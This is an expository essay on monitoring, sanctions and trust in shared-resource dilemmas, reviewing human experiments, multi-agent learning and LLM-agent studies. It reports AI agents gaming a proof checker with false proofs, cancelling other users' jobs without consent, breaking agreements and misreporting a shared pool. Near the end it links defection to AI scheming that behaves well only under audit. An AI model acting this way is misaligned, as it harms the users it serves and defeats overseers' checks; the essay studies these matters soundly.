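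It is less certain than the averages suggest that ordinary punishment under noise did worse than no punishment. A regression on the individual data finds a loss, but a direct comparison of group averages can't rule out that there was none. It is clearer that strong punishment did better than ordinary punishment.

The result also does not show that a severe penalty can make up for rare detection, because the records in this experiment exposed every free rider and the only errors were false alarms. Severity seems to help less when detection is unreliable. In *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, Baumann and Friehe found that potential violators responded strongly to the probability of punishment but not to its size. In an experiment by Sousa (2010), the option to punish did not raise cooperation when the penalty was unlikely to take effect.

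Baumann and Friehe also found that outsiders considered the quality of the evidence when deciding whether to punish. Group members who have just lost money to a suspected free rider may be less careful, so it could matter who decides. *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2015) compared individual punishment with punishment by majority vote. Voting led to more cooperation and higher earnings whether or not the records were accurate, mainly because it reduced the punishment of people who had contributed.

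When members see different signals, a vote could also filter out errors. In the 50% version of the earlier experiment, at least one of three members would see a low figure for a full contributor 58% of the time, but two or more would see one only 16% of the time. Giving one person the power to punish does not pool evidence in this way. Fischer and colleagues (2016) tested that arrangement in *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment*. Members stopped perversely punishing contributors, but cooperation did not increase.

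### From students to long-lived groups

Five students who have shared a screen for an hour differ from a group that has shared a lake for generations, so laboratory results may not hold in the field. *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas* (Kopelman, Weber and Messick, 2002), a review of experiments on shared resources, cites a comparison across several fields of research in which laboratory and field studies generally found effects of similar size. That is some reason to trust the laboratory results, but it is little evidence about noise and punishment in particular.

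The number of rounds clearly matters. Ambrus and Greiner describe an earlier 50-round experiment with accurate information, in which the costs of punishment outweighed its benefits for roughly the first ten rounds. After that, people rarely needed to punish, and the benefits exceeded the costs. The ten-round games of Grechenig and colleagues may therefore have captured mostly the costly early period. But noise still made ordinary punishment costly over 50 rounds, and earnings under noise had levelled off by the second half, so more rounds would probably not have changed the result.

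A more serious difference is that members of these groups couldn't track one another's behaviour over time. Grechenig and colleagues gave players new labels every round, and Ambrus and Greiner showed the other members in random order, so nobody could tell whether an apparent free rider had also looked like one in earlier rounds. With a 10% error rate, an honest member has a one in 100,000 chance of five bad records in a row, whereas a persistent free rider is certain to have them. Before responding, fishers who know each other can wait for such a pattern and ask a neighbour what happened. The experiments therefore probably exaggerate how often a settled community would punish the wrong person.

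Other differences have the opposite effect. Unlike the participants, who knew exactly how often a signal was wrong, fishers don't know how often a low catch means a neighbour is cheating, and they may be too confident in their suspicions. They also can't take their earnings and leave a feud behind, as the participants could.

Grechenig and colleagues cite a study across several cultures in which the option to punish raised contributions much more in some places than in others. The size of an effect in one student population is therefore a poor guide to its size elsewhere. The direction of the effects is better supported, because conditional cooperators among the Ethiopian forest users are also willing to respond to others.

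Long-lived groups have also had far more time than Janssen's participants to adapt their rules to what they can see. The participants harvested for a total of 24 minutes, and only a few groups thought of waiting where everyone could see them. Irrigators who take turns at a canal gate have had generations to develop a similar idea.

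## What artificial agents do when they share a resource

A researcher who uses software agents instead of Janssen's students can control exactly what each agent sees and repeat the same game many times. The researcher can also give one agent the resource to itself to test whether the agent can manage it at all. This test is useful because a group can exhaust a resource even when every agent sees everything. Better monitoring would not help if the agents don't understand that the stock needs time to recover, or if they understand this but can't agree on who should take less.

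### Apples, contracts and broken promises

Perolat and colleagues had agents collect apples on a map. Apples grow back faster where more remain nearby, but if agents take every apple in an area, none grow back there until the game restarts. Each agent sees only the part of the map around it and can fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. Firing brings no reward and takes time away from collecting.

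An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest apples sustainably, so the learning method could handle the resource. Groups first went through a collapse. For about the first 900 games of training, the agents were still bad at finding apples, and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at it and stripped the map about halfway through each game. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when they moved at random.

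Harvests began to recover after about 1,500 games because the agents had learned to shoot rivals with a beam when apples were scarce. This left fewer agents harvesting at any moment, so the stock survived. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents learned to harvest much less sustainably. In another version, only one of twelve agents had the beam. That agent took over a small territory, kept the others out, and collected more apples than they did. Inequality was higher on maps where it was easier to keep others out.

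These agents made no agreement, so none of them had to detect a breach. An agent guarding a territory only has to notice an intruder within its field of view, which is much easier than estimating how much eleven others have taken across the whole map. Perolat and colleagues varied who could exclude whom but not how far the agents could see, so the experiment can't show how much the agents' limited view contributed to the collapse.

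Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, let agents make binding contracts instead. One agent proposes a rule that moves rewards between agents depending on what they do, and the rule takes effect only if everyone accepts it. Suppose the two agents on the lake accept a contract under which a cheater transfers 2 to the other agent, so the transfers cancel if both cheat. A lone cheater then ends the season with 2 instead of 4, and its partner with 2 instead of 0. Each agent now does better by complying, whether the other complies (3 against 2) or cheats (2 against 1). Any transfer above 1 would have this effect, even for agents that ignore future seasons, because the cheater is penalized in the same season.

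The paper proves more generally that if the agents observe the game fully and can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, they maximise the group's total reward in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning one where no agent could gain by changing its plan at any point in the game. The division can be very unequal, since the agent that proposes the contract keeps all the gains from it. In experiments that included apple harvesting and cleaning a polluted river, agents trained with the paper's method did about as well as a single program controlling all of them, or better.

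The contracts work because the environment tracks every action and adjusts the rewards itself. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that an agent therefore cannot "break" a contract. The environment deducts the fine even if the agent would rather leave, whereas on the lake an agent would refuse to pay a fine larger than the agreement was worth to it.

Christoffersen and colleagues also describe a simpler kind of contract that depends only on how the state of the world changes, not on what anyone did. It requires that a deviation by one agent lead to states that neither compliance nor another agent's deviation could produce. Neither a single fish count nor separate counts for the north and south of the lake meet this requirement, although the separate counts were enough for the patient players of Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, who needed only a difference in probabilities.

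Nothing in the board game Diplomacy forces agents to keep their promises. DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy* describes how seven players negotiate each turn and then reveal their moves at the same time, so everyone can see at once who broke an agreement. Even so, agents that broke agreements when it suited them did much better than agents that always kept them.

DeepMind then varied how the agents responded to a breach. Some refused to negotiate with the offender again. Others changed their own goals and set out to weaken it. Both responses made breaking agreements less advantageous, and active retaliation had the larger effect. An agent trained over many games to exploit the retaliators still kept more than 99.7% of its contracts. It broke the rest mostly late in the game, when the gain was large and the victim had little power left to respond. This is close to the lake's benchmark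 with perfect observation, including the problem of the last season. The result shows how much sanctions can do when it takes no effort to detect a breach and identify the offender, but not how they would work if players could hide their moves.

### Language models and foresight

Most experiments since 2024 use agents that run on large language models. These agents start with a good deal of knowledge about fishing limits and fairness, and they can discuss an agreement. The usual starting point is GovSim, a simulation by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues (2024). Its agents harvest a renewable resource for up to 12 rounds, and they talk and reflect between harvests. The main measure is how many rounds the resource lasts.

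According to *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), GovSim's agents cooperated better when their prompt included a warning that the lake would be empty if everyone fished more than a certain amount. The prompt contained no information about what the others were doing, so the improvement suggests that the agents had not worked out what would happen if everyone took as much as they did.

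Later projects have repeated GovSim in other languages and added punishment. CoopEval (2026), by Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues, compares mechanisms for sustaining cooperation in social dilemmas more generally. Gupta and colleagues suspected that models given a full description of the payoffs might simply recall a familiar strategy, so their agents have to learn the consequences of fishing from experience. Each agent sees the fish stock, its own results, the group's current norm, and a summary of what a few randomly chosen peers recently did and earned. It then decides how hard to fish and whether to give up some of its own payoff to punish another agent. Afterward, the agents propose norms in ordinary language and vote on them. A run lasts at most 50 rounds and ends early if the stock collapses or any agent starves.

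The researchers first tested the set-up with simple rule-following agents. When they switched off punishment after 15 rounds, cooperation declined quickly and the stock ran out sooner. They did not repeat this test with language models, so the study can't say how much monitoring and punishment contributed to the models' results. For the models, they removed voting, learning from peers, or both:

| What the agents could do | Average rounds survived |
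|---|---|
| Neither vote on a norm nor learn from peers | 16.2 |
| Learn from peers only | 17.6 |
| Vote on a norm only | 27.1 |

Language models in this simulation imitate others by reading about their results, so removing imitation in effect hides those results. This is the closest the study comes to varying what agents can observe, and groups sometimes lasted longer when agents saw less. Groups that began with selfish attitudes and could only vote lasted 38 rounds on average, compared with 21 across all versions. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents who see peers' earnings may copy whoever is doing best in the short run, which on a lake is often whoever is overfishing. In Janssen's experiment, seeing a fast harvester may have discouraged people who were willing to hold back, whereas here it may have shown agents a profitable strategy.

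The effect depended on the model. With voting alone, groups running on GPT-4o lasted 17 rounds, while groups running on the other models tested lasted 32.

When fish grew quickly, groups of smaller models that began with altruistic attitudes sometimes starved because they caught too little. Detecting more violators would not have saved them, because their norm was too strict. When fish grew slowly, the smaller models tended to exhaust the stock early whatever attitude they began with, which also suggests poor planning more than hidden cheating.

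### Hundreds of agents and a single number

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by a different problem. Many AI assistants may use the same online service, which slows down for everyone when they send too many requests. The assistants don't know each other and can't negotiate.

In the researchers' model, each agent sees only how many agents cooperated in the previous round. This number is always correct, so every agent knows exactly how many breaches occurred, but not who committed them.

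Three language models wrote the agents' strategies, first in words and then as short programs, under instructions to serve either the group or themselves. The programs played 20 rounds of three games, in groups of 4 to 256. In one game, each agent could harvest a shared resource with restraint or intensively. Intensive harvesting doubles an agent's catch for that round. By the game's growth formula, one intensive harvester in a group of four, starting from a full stock, leaves the next round's stock 16% lower. In a group of 256, it leaves the stock only 0.2% lower, so the damage barely affects the offender.

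The models' programs differed considerably in how much they earned as a group. Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to switch to whichever model and instruction had earned other users more. When the users' agents played in large groups, the population moved towards selfish strategies and low earnings.

That outcome fits Wolitzky's theory of large societies, in which a single shared number carries too little information to discipline many people. But the experiment varied group size and not the signal, so it can't show whether identifying the cheats would have helped. In the one-observer experiment by Leung and colleagues, cooperation became established once agents learned who had cheated others, although those agents could also choose their partners.

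Writing the strategy as a program helps monitoring because a developer can read it, test it and reject it before it runs, which a record of past behaviour doesn't allow. But in the simulation, the other users learn only which model and general instruction a peer chose, not what the program does.

### When one agent sees more than the others

Few experiments with language models change who can see what while keeping the resource the same. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) does so by giving one agent a privileged position. Four agents share a pool of 120 units for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles, up to 120, and the pool collapses if fewer than 12 units remain. The group can take 60 units from a full pool every round without shrinking it. When an agent takes 3 units, it gains 1 point, but every agent, itself included, loses three-quarters of a point, so each agent benefits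 from taking more even though the group loses overall.

In the equal version, all four agents see the size of the pool and choose at the same time, each taking up to 30 units. In the boss version, three workers choose first, then the boss sees what each of them took and chooses, also up to 30 units. In the king version, the king also goes last and sees everything, but can take all that is left. In the final version, only the king sees the true size of the pool, and it can announce a false figure to the others before they choose.

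Borah reports five runs of each version for six models. Added together, they give:

| Version | Runs that lasted all 12 rounds | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|---|
| Equals | 27 of 30 | 11.5 |
| Boss | 14 of 30 | 8.2 |
| King | 7 of 30 | 4.5 |
| King who can misreport the pool | 4 of 30 | 3.8 |

With a boss, the number of surviving groups fell by almost half, even though a boss may take no more than anyone else. Its only advantages are that it sees the others' choices and acts after them. The experiment can't separate their effects, since the boss always has both. But it does show that extra information can be harmful if only one party has it and the others can't respond until the next round.

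The misreporting version most directly tests the effect of hiding the stock, but its evidence is weak. The drop from 7 surviving runs to 4 could easily be chance. Four of the six models had already failed in every run with a king who could not misreport, so their survival rate could not fall. For one of the other two, OpenAI's o3, the pool lasted slightly longer on average when the king could lie. The study therefore provides much better evidence about unequal power than about hidden information.

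The models also differed in foresight. In the surviving runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the last round, then took a large share. A king who plans like this understands the resource and recognises that nothing follows the final round. GPT-4o-mini emptied the pool in the first or second round in nearly every run as king, and so gave up eleven rounds of income.

### Different users, one budget

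In these simulations, the agents' only task is to manage the resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead gave agents ordinary work for different people who happened to need the same limited resource. The research, part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, covered five recent models and 77 scenarios. Each scenario compared a single coordinator acting for all the users with a team that had a separate agent for each user. In some teams, the agents could message each other, and in others they could not.

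A coordinator resembles an overseer because it receives every user's request. But it also makes all the decisions and has no rival, so the difference between a coordinator's results and a team's reflects more than the value of observation.

One group of scenarios has 4 to 16 researchers sharing an overnight budget for the use of a language model. The budget is too small for all their jobs, and some jobs matter more than others. As a percentage of the best possible result, the two Claude models achieved:

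| | Coordinator | Team with messages | Team without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 30 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

Communication helped a good deal, but the teams were still far behind. In teams of 4, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol's did anything at all, but in teams of 16 only 10% and 25% did. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on work they never finished. Anthropic saw a related decline in simulations where 10 to 80 agents wrote software together. In larger groups, a smaller fraction of proposed changes ended up in the shared code, and the drop was steep for two of the older models.

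Paliskara and colleagues then added a team leader with no jobs of its own. Every kind of leader, including one that could only give advice, improved the Claude teams' results. Teams with a leader and an instruction to rank jobs by value beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight. The users' agents still had their separate requests, so the teams had mainly lacked a leader to set priorities.

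Results from a second environment, in which four users wanted software fixes merged before a deadline, suggested the same. Without instructions on priorities, teams achieved about 80% of the best possible value, compared with over 90% for the coordinator. When every agent knew the release manager's order of priority and a leader began by dropping the last fix, teams reached 97%.

Some agents solved the shortage by force. In the budget scenarios, agents running on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between four and seven times per run. Sonnet 5's agents did so about 0.6 times per run, and Opus 5's never did. Runs with this interference usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without it, much as the apple harvesters' beam protected the apples. The users whose jobs disappeared might not have considered that a success. (A Claude model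 judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.)

### Information that never arrives, or goes unused

Two of the environments in Worse Together vary what an agent knows. In the first, agents book urgent patients into a clinic's full calendar, which means moving someone else's routine appointment. Each patient's agent can read shared notes and the calendar. The facts that show why the patient is urgent all come from a single call in half the scenarios and are spread over two to five calls in the rest.

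GPT-5.6-sol's teams succeeded with 93% of patients when the facts came together and 57% when they were scattered, while the coordinator's rate fell only from 97% to 93%. Opus 5's teams succeeded with about 70% of patients either way. Among the patients they failed when facts were scattered, some agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases. In 57% of cases, the agent handling the patient had them when it last acted but still didn't make the booking, often offering a later day to avoid displacing anyone.

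Clearer instructions helped those patients, though more information would hardly have done so. The researchers told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, to act on facts it heard from other callers, and to make the booking before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, the success rate of Opus 5's teams rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Being able to send messages had made these teams worse: in the runs available for comparison, silent teams succeeded 81% of the time and talking teams 70%. The silent agents could still see the state of the resource through the calendar and notes.

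In the other environment, personal assistants place a group order or make a joint booking, and one user has a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. In nearly every completed team run, the agent that placed the order either belonged to that user or had been sent the request. But by the time the agent ordered, the message had reached the text it was working from in only about half to two-thirds of runs. The order matched the request in 56% to 68% of runs where the message had reached that text, compared with 19% to 36% where it had not.

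Runs in which messages arrived on time may have gone better for other reasons, so the researchers reran failed episodes with a block that stopped an agent from ordering until it had read its messages. With the block, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers simply tried again. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. Letting only a team leader place the order made no difference, although relying on a leader had remedied the shared-budget problem.

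This is good evidence that agents sometimes harm each other because information doesn't reach them in time. It is weaker evidence about monitoring, because the users in these scenarios had not agreed on limits, so there were no secret breaches to detect. An agent that reads a request still cannot check whether its peers are telling the truth, and in the same environment more than half of the Claude teams' runs contained at least one unsupported claim about a person.

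### A hundred agents that could report but not punish

*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, comes closer to monitoring an agreement. It describes 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on 71 mathematical problems under instructions that forbade cheating. A problem closed once an automated checker accepted a proof, so each problem one agent closed left fewer for the others. All the agents could read a library of accepted proofs, post on a public board, send private messages and file reports.

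The agents had correctly solved 37 problems when one of them found a flaw in the checker. Use of the flaw spread through the group in about 27 minutes, and false proofs closed the remaining 34 problems. The agents divided as follows:

| Behaviour | Share of the 100 agents |
|---|---|
| Exploited the flaw | 9% |
| Followed the rules at first, then exploited it | 5% |
| Warned others or reported the cheating | 24% |
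| Never became aware of it | 62% |

Nearly two-thirds of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw raised the alarm. Nobody had told them to look for cheating or offered them a reward for finding it, whereas the checkers that Alechina and colleagues designed are paid in tokens. One agent discovered the false proofs after losing a difficult problem, much as a fisher at Alanya discovers cheating when he finds another boat at the site that should be his. It warned other agents, filed reports and stopped working until someone restored the system's integrity. Another confirmed the flaw for itself, posted a public warning and left the simulation.

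None of this stopped the cheating. The agents could not remove a false proof, reopen a problem, block an offender or impose a penalty, and nobody was monitoring the reports as they came in. In terms of the lake example, the detection probability was high but an alarm had no consequences, so a cheater risked nothing. The agents that stopped work in protest put themselves at a disadvantage and left more problems available to the cheaters. Some agents that had started honestly began cheating after they saw the checker accept false proofs, as a conditional cooperator might.

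The open library let honest agents find the evidence, but it also showed other agents how the cheating worked. Although every agent could read it, 62 never noticed anything wrong. Kumari reports no comparison with a group that lacked the library or the messages, so the counts can't show whether openness reduced the cheating or spread it.

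## Whether observation builds trust or replaces it

Fishers who have checked on one another for ten years without finding a breach might decide to stop because their neighbours have proved honest. Or they might conclude that the checks kept everyone honest and should continue. The right choice depends on how much they can infer about unobserved behaviour from observed behaviour, and on what they mean by trust.

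### Belief, reliance and assurance

One account treats trust as a belief. *Theoretical Foundations of Trust* quotes a 1988 definition by the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who describes trust as a level of subjective probability. A trusts B to the degree that A expects B to perform some action, and A forms this expectation before it can monitor the action, or regardless of whether it ever can. A might be 70% or 99% sure of B. On the lake, trust has meant a belief of this kind, held strongly enough to act on, and observation supplies the evidence for it.

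On the other account, trust means relying on someone without checking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who trust others must accept some risk of being let down. They can reduce the risk by monitoring or constraining those they trust, but doing so past some threshold may leave less room for trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* raises the same possibility. A fisher who follows a neighbour's boat every night may be certain that it stayed out of the closed ground, but it would be odd to say that he trusts the neighbour to stay out, because he relies on monitoring instead.

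Gambetta's definition resolves part of the disagreement because it treats trust as a probability that A assigns to an action A has not yet observed. Learning what B did last season can raise A's trust in B for this season, while watching B throughout this season makes that trust less necessary.

A may expect B to comply because of trust or because of assurance. *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (Yamagishi and Yamagishi, 1994) defines trust as a bias in how people judge a partner about whom they have incomplete information, and assurance as the perception that the partner's incentives will lead it to cooperate. Roughly, A trusts B if it thinks well of B's character, and has assurance if it thinks B would lose by cheating. The conditions on patience and detection that sustain the lake's agreement provide assurance, and they work even if A has a low opinion of B.

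Yamagishi and Yamagishi argue that people who face uncertain partners tend to commit to a relationship in which cooperation is assured. They lose out by staying if better partners are available elsewhere, and trusting people in general makes it easier to leave, though users of a single lake have little use for this freedom. *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan* (Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe, 1998) tested part of Yamagishi and Yamagishi's theory in two experiments. As predicted, uncertainty led people to form commitments with particular partners, and people with high general trust did so less often.

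### What a clean record is worth

The belief account makes it possible to calculate how much trust a good record should produce. Suppose A is 70% sure that B never cheats, and the only alternative is that B cheats every season. The detection probability is p and there are no false alarms. An honest B will always have a clean record, while a cheating B will have one after n seasons with probability (1 − p)^n. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, A's confidence after n clean seasons is

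**0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3(1 − p)^n).**

| Detection probability p | Confidence after ten clean seasons | Clean seasons needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | never |
| 0.01 | 72% | 209 |
| 0.1 | 87% | 20 |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 4 |

If nobody could detect a breach, A would have no more reason to believe B is honest after years of compliance than on the first day. Honest parties therefore can't earn trust by complying with an agreement whose breaches are hard to detect. Trust has to come from somewhere else, such as past dealings in which a breach would have been visible. For this reason, honest parties may prefer a closed zone to a catch quota, even if the zone is less convenient, and may volunteer to land their fish where everyone can see.

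The result also depends on what kind of cheating A suspects. A partner that cheats only occasionally looks much like one that never cheats. If the alternative to an honest B is one that cheats in one season out of ten, ten clean seasons raise A's confidence only to 80%, even with p = 0.5.

False alarms make trust even harder to earn. The noisy fish count sets off an alarm in 13% of seasons if B cheats and 5% if everyone complies, so one alarm cancels the effect of about eleven clean seasons. An honest B can expect one alarm in 20 seasons, and with exactly one, A's confidence rises from 70% to about 82%. But about a quarter of honest partners would have two or more alarms in that time, and A would trust them less after 20 seasons of compliance than at the start.

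A also has to decide how confident it must be before complying, given what it would lose if B cheats. Suppose A can either fish freely from the start or keep the agreement until an alarm, and an honest B would also end the agreement after an alarm. Assume again that there are no false alarms, and measure earnings relative to their level after a collapse.

If B is honest, keeping the agreement brings A 2 a season, while fishing freely brings 3 a season until B gets an alarm. If B always cheats, keeping the agreement costs A 1 a season until A gets an alarm, and fishing freely brings nothing. Let t be A's confidence that B is honest. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

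**t ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δp).**

At δ = 0.9, A needs to be only about 6% sure that B is honest if it can detect every breach, because it would lose just one season's earnings before finding out. It needs to be 11% sure if p = 0.5 and 56% sure if p = 0.1. Below p = 0.056, even certainty isn't enough, because A would gain by cheating an honest partner.

With poor observation, A therefore needs more confidence in B at the start and gains confidence more slowly. If p = 0.1 and A begins only 50% sure of B, A will fish freely, and B will never get the chance to show that it would keep an agreement. Easier checks could get the two started, and several seasons with no violations found could then make A confident enough to continue with weaker checks.

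### Good behaviour only when watched

These calculations assume that B behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Now suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance that B is honest, a 10% chance that B always cheats, and a 20% chance that B complies only when it knows someone is watching. A announces its checks in advance, and each check reveals any breach.

If B passes the first check, A can rule out that B always cheats, and A's confidence that B is honest rises to 70/90, or 78%. Passing more checks doesn't raise it further. A can be certain that B will comply when checked, but further checks don't make A any surer that B will comply between them. More accurate checks wouldn't help, since these are already perfect.

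A learns more from checks that B can't predict, because B's conduct in the checked seasons is then a fair sample of its conduct in all of them. If B wants to cheat only when unobserved, it has to guess when that is, and A will eventually catch it if it keeps trying. If the risk deters B, it complies in every season, though A still can't tell whether it would comply if the checks stopped.

It is uncertain how many people behave this way. In experiments, observation modestly raises cooperation on average, which suggests that some people do, but the same average increase could come from a few people changing completely or many changing a little.

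Effective deterrence, like announced checks, keeps A from learning whether B is honest. Suppose the 30% of partners who are not honest are opportunists, who cheat whenever they gain by it. At δ = 0.7 and with no false alarms, they gain by cheating if p is below about 0.21. At p = 0.2, an opportunist cheats every season, so ten clean seasons raise A's confidence that B is honest from 70% to 96%. At p = 0.25, an opportunist complies too, so A's confidence stays at 70% however many clean seasons pass.

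With the slightly better monitoring, A can be sure that B will comply but loses the chance to learn what B is like. A will usually prefer the assurance, since it protects the fish from the first season. The lost chance to learn matters if the monitoring later fails or the gain from cheating rises, because B's long record of compliance won't help A predict what B will do.

### Can control make people behave worse?

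In the model, a partner that complies out of honesty keeps complying when observed, but some researchers suspect that people who would have cooperated freely may do less once someone controls them. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this in an experiment where an agent received 120 units of experimental money and chose how many to give to a principal, who gained two units for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could either impose a minimum gift or leave the agent free.

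Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum, and most of those who gave less said they took the decision as a sign of distrust. If agents care only about money, a minimum should never hurt the principal, because a selfish agent would otherwise give nothing and a generous one could still give as much as before.

Whether the principal gains or loses from control depends on the minimum. For example, an agent might freely give 30 units but give only the minimum when controlled. If the minimum is 10, the agent gives 20 fewer units and the principal loses 40, because each unit is worth two to the principal. If the minimum is 40, the principal gains 20 compared with trusting the agent. A mild control may therefore be worse than none, because it offends people without requiring much of them.

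Later studies found a weaker effect. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner and Ziegelmeyer, 2007) reports an unsuccessful attempt to replicate the version with a medium-sized minimum. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012) reports four repetitions of the experiment. They largely confirmed that hidden costs exist, but the costs were usually too small to outweigh the benefits of control. FORRT's online replication atlas, in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*, records the 2012 result as mixed. Some people probably do respond badly to control, but the original experiment is a poor guide to how much a principal should expect to lose.

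The experiment also differs from monitoring on a lake. A minimum gift restricts what the agent can do, whereas a camera on deck only records it. The principal could see the gift with or without a minimum, so the experiment didn't test observation. It also had one party control the other, while users of a commons can agree to watch each other. A fisher might resent a tracker that nobody else has to carry, but not one that is on every boat. In a later version of the experiment, the hidden cost disappeared when the binding minimum applied to both parties.

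The trials of paid monitors in six countries are closer to a shared-resource setting. If monitoring generally weakened people's sense of obligation, stewardship should have fallen where communities adopted it, but the trials showed no consistent effect. This is weak evidence against a general weakening, though monitoring could still weaken obligation in particular places.

### Checking less often after a good record

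If trust means relying on someone without checking, people can still use evidence to decide whom to trust. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, turned this idea into a strategy for a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which checking a partner's move lowers a player's payoff. A trust-based cooperator starts with tit-for-tat, checks its partner every round, and keeps a tally of the partner's cooperative moves minus uncooperative ones. Once the tally reaches a threshold, the player cooperates without checking in most rounds, chosen at random, and checks in the rest. If it catches the partner cheating, it permanently returns to tit-for-tat and checks every round.

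In the main version, two players who cooperate each earn 1 point a round, and two who cheat earn nothing. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Each check deducts 0.25 points. A trust-based cooperator checks every round until it reaches the trust threshold of 3, then checks in a quarter of rounds. Over 50 rounds with an honest partner, it makes about 15 checks and ends with 46.3 points. A tit-for-tat player checks every round and ends with 37.5.

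Han and colleagues let the two strategies compete in a simulated population of 100, along with players that always cooperated, players that always cheated, and trust-based defectors, which cooperate until the threshold and then always cheat. Players tended to copy those who earned more and occasionally tried something new. When a check cost up to about 0.3, the population spent more time using trust-based cooperation than any other strategy. When checks were free, tit-for-tat did about as well, since skipping them saved nothing. When checks were very expensive, always cheating was the most common strategy, though adding the trust-based strategies still raised cooperation.

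The saving comes with a risk of betrayal. A trust-based defector who meets a trust-based cooperator behaves perfectly for the first three rounds, so no amount of attention in those rounds would expose it. It then cheats until a random check catches it:

| How often the truster checks after the threshold | Average rounds of undetected cheating | What the defector earns from them | What it would earn by cooperating for the other 47 rounds |
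|---|---|---|---|
| One round in 4 | 4 | 8 | 47 |
| One round in 25 | 21 | 43 | 47 |
| One round in 30 | 24 | 48 | 47 |

A truster that still checks one round in four gives its partner little reason to betray it. If it checks only once in 30 rounds, betrayal yields a slightly higher payoff than honesty. These figures follow from the model's payoffs and leave out the defector's own checking costs.

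In the simulations, trust-based cooperation did best at an intermediate rate of checking. When checking reduced payoffs only slightly but trusters rarely checked, trust-based strategies lowered cooperation, because defectors exploited the trusters and multiplied. Defectors also took over when the interaction was short and the stakes were extremely high. Trusters can tolerate an occasional betrayal more easily if they have many rounds of cooperation to make up for it.

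Han and colleagues gave the truster and the defector the same threshold, so the defector always knew when its partner relaxed. They describe this as the worst case for trust. A real truster could keep its threshold secret, so a partner that wanted to exploit it would have to cooperate for longer or risk cheating too soon.

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to other games and to players that sometimes make mistakes. In a prisoner's dilemma, the trust-based strategies raised cooperation most when players chose the wrong action in 2% to 3% of rounds. A player that checks every round sees every mistake and retaliates, and two tit-for-tat players can then keep punishing each other. A truster misses most mistakes, so cooperation continues. Less observation helps in much the same way as a forgiving response to false alarms on the lake.

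How far players should cut back on checking depends on the temptation to cheat. When players made mistakes, reducing checks from one round in four to one in 25 lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but raised it in two games where cheating was less tempting. One was the stag hunt, in which a player does best by cooperating if it expects its partner to cooperate. Without mistakes, trust-based strategies barely increased cooperation in the stag hunt, because players who always cooperated could do well there without losing any of their payoff to checks.

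The models simplify trust by assuming that checks are always accurate, that the threshold and rate of checking are fixed, and that a player who loses trust can never regain it. Perret and colleagues suggest that if players could rebuild trust, cooperation might last longer, but defectors might also get a second chance. The models also cover only pairs of players. On a lake with many users, one truster may benefit from checks that others make.

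Some evidence suggests that people behave as the models predict. Perret and colleagues cite an experiment with the trust game, in which an investor sends money to a second player, the sum grows on the way, and the second player decides how much to return. When investors had to pay to learn what the other player had done, they checked less, and checked less often in later rounds.

Perret and colleagues propose measuring trust by how often someone chooses not to pay for a check. The measure works for both people and software because it requires no access to anyone's thoughts. But a person may skip a check because it is too expensive or because little is at stake, so an experiment would have to hold the price and the stakes constant. The measure also can't distinguish trust in a partner's character from assurance, since a player may stop checking because it thinks its partner would no longer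 gain by cheating.

Perret and colleagues also connect trust-based defection with scheming, where an AI system appears to share its developers' goals during training but pursues other goals after deployment, when the developers watch it less closely. In the model, the cost of a check corresponds to the cost of auditing the system. They suggest adapting the model to find auditing arrangements that reduce opportunities for scheming, but they have not done so. Random checks would also protect the truster less if the system could distinguish a test from ordinary use.

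### How much checking to keep

On both accounts, a good record can justify less checking. Suppose a check on the lake costs A 0.1, catches half of all breaches, and is worth 5 when it catches one. Judged by what it might catch, a check is worthwhile only if A thinks there is more than a 4% chance that B is cheating. If A starts out 70% sure that B is honest, and thinks that B otherwise cheats every season, then four seasons of checks that find nothing are enough to make further checks not worthwhile. If trust is belief, A now trusts B enough to stop checking, whereas if trust is reliance, A begins to trust B when A stops checking.

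The belief account and the reliance account differ over checks made after the fourth season. If A treats checks only as a way to learn about B, it should stop checking completely at that point. But a partner that expected this could comply for four seasons and then cheat. A therefore needs to keep making some checks, even if it doesn't expect them to reveal anything, because the prospect of being checked gives such a partner a reason to comply. On the belief account, these checks are compatible with trust and may help to justify it. On the reliance account, they show that A doesn't fully trust B, however confident A is.

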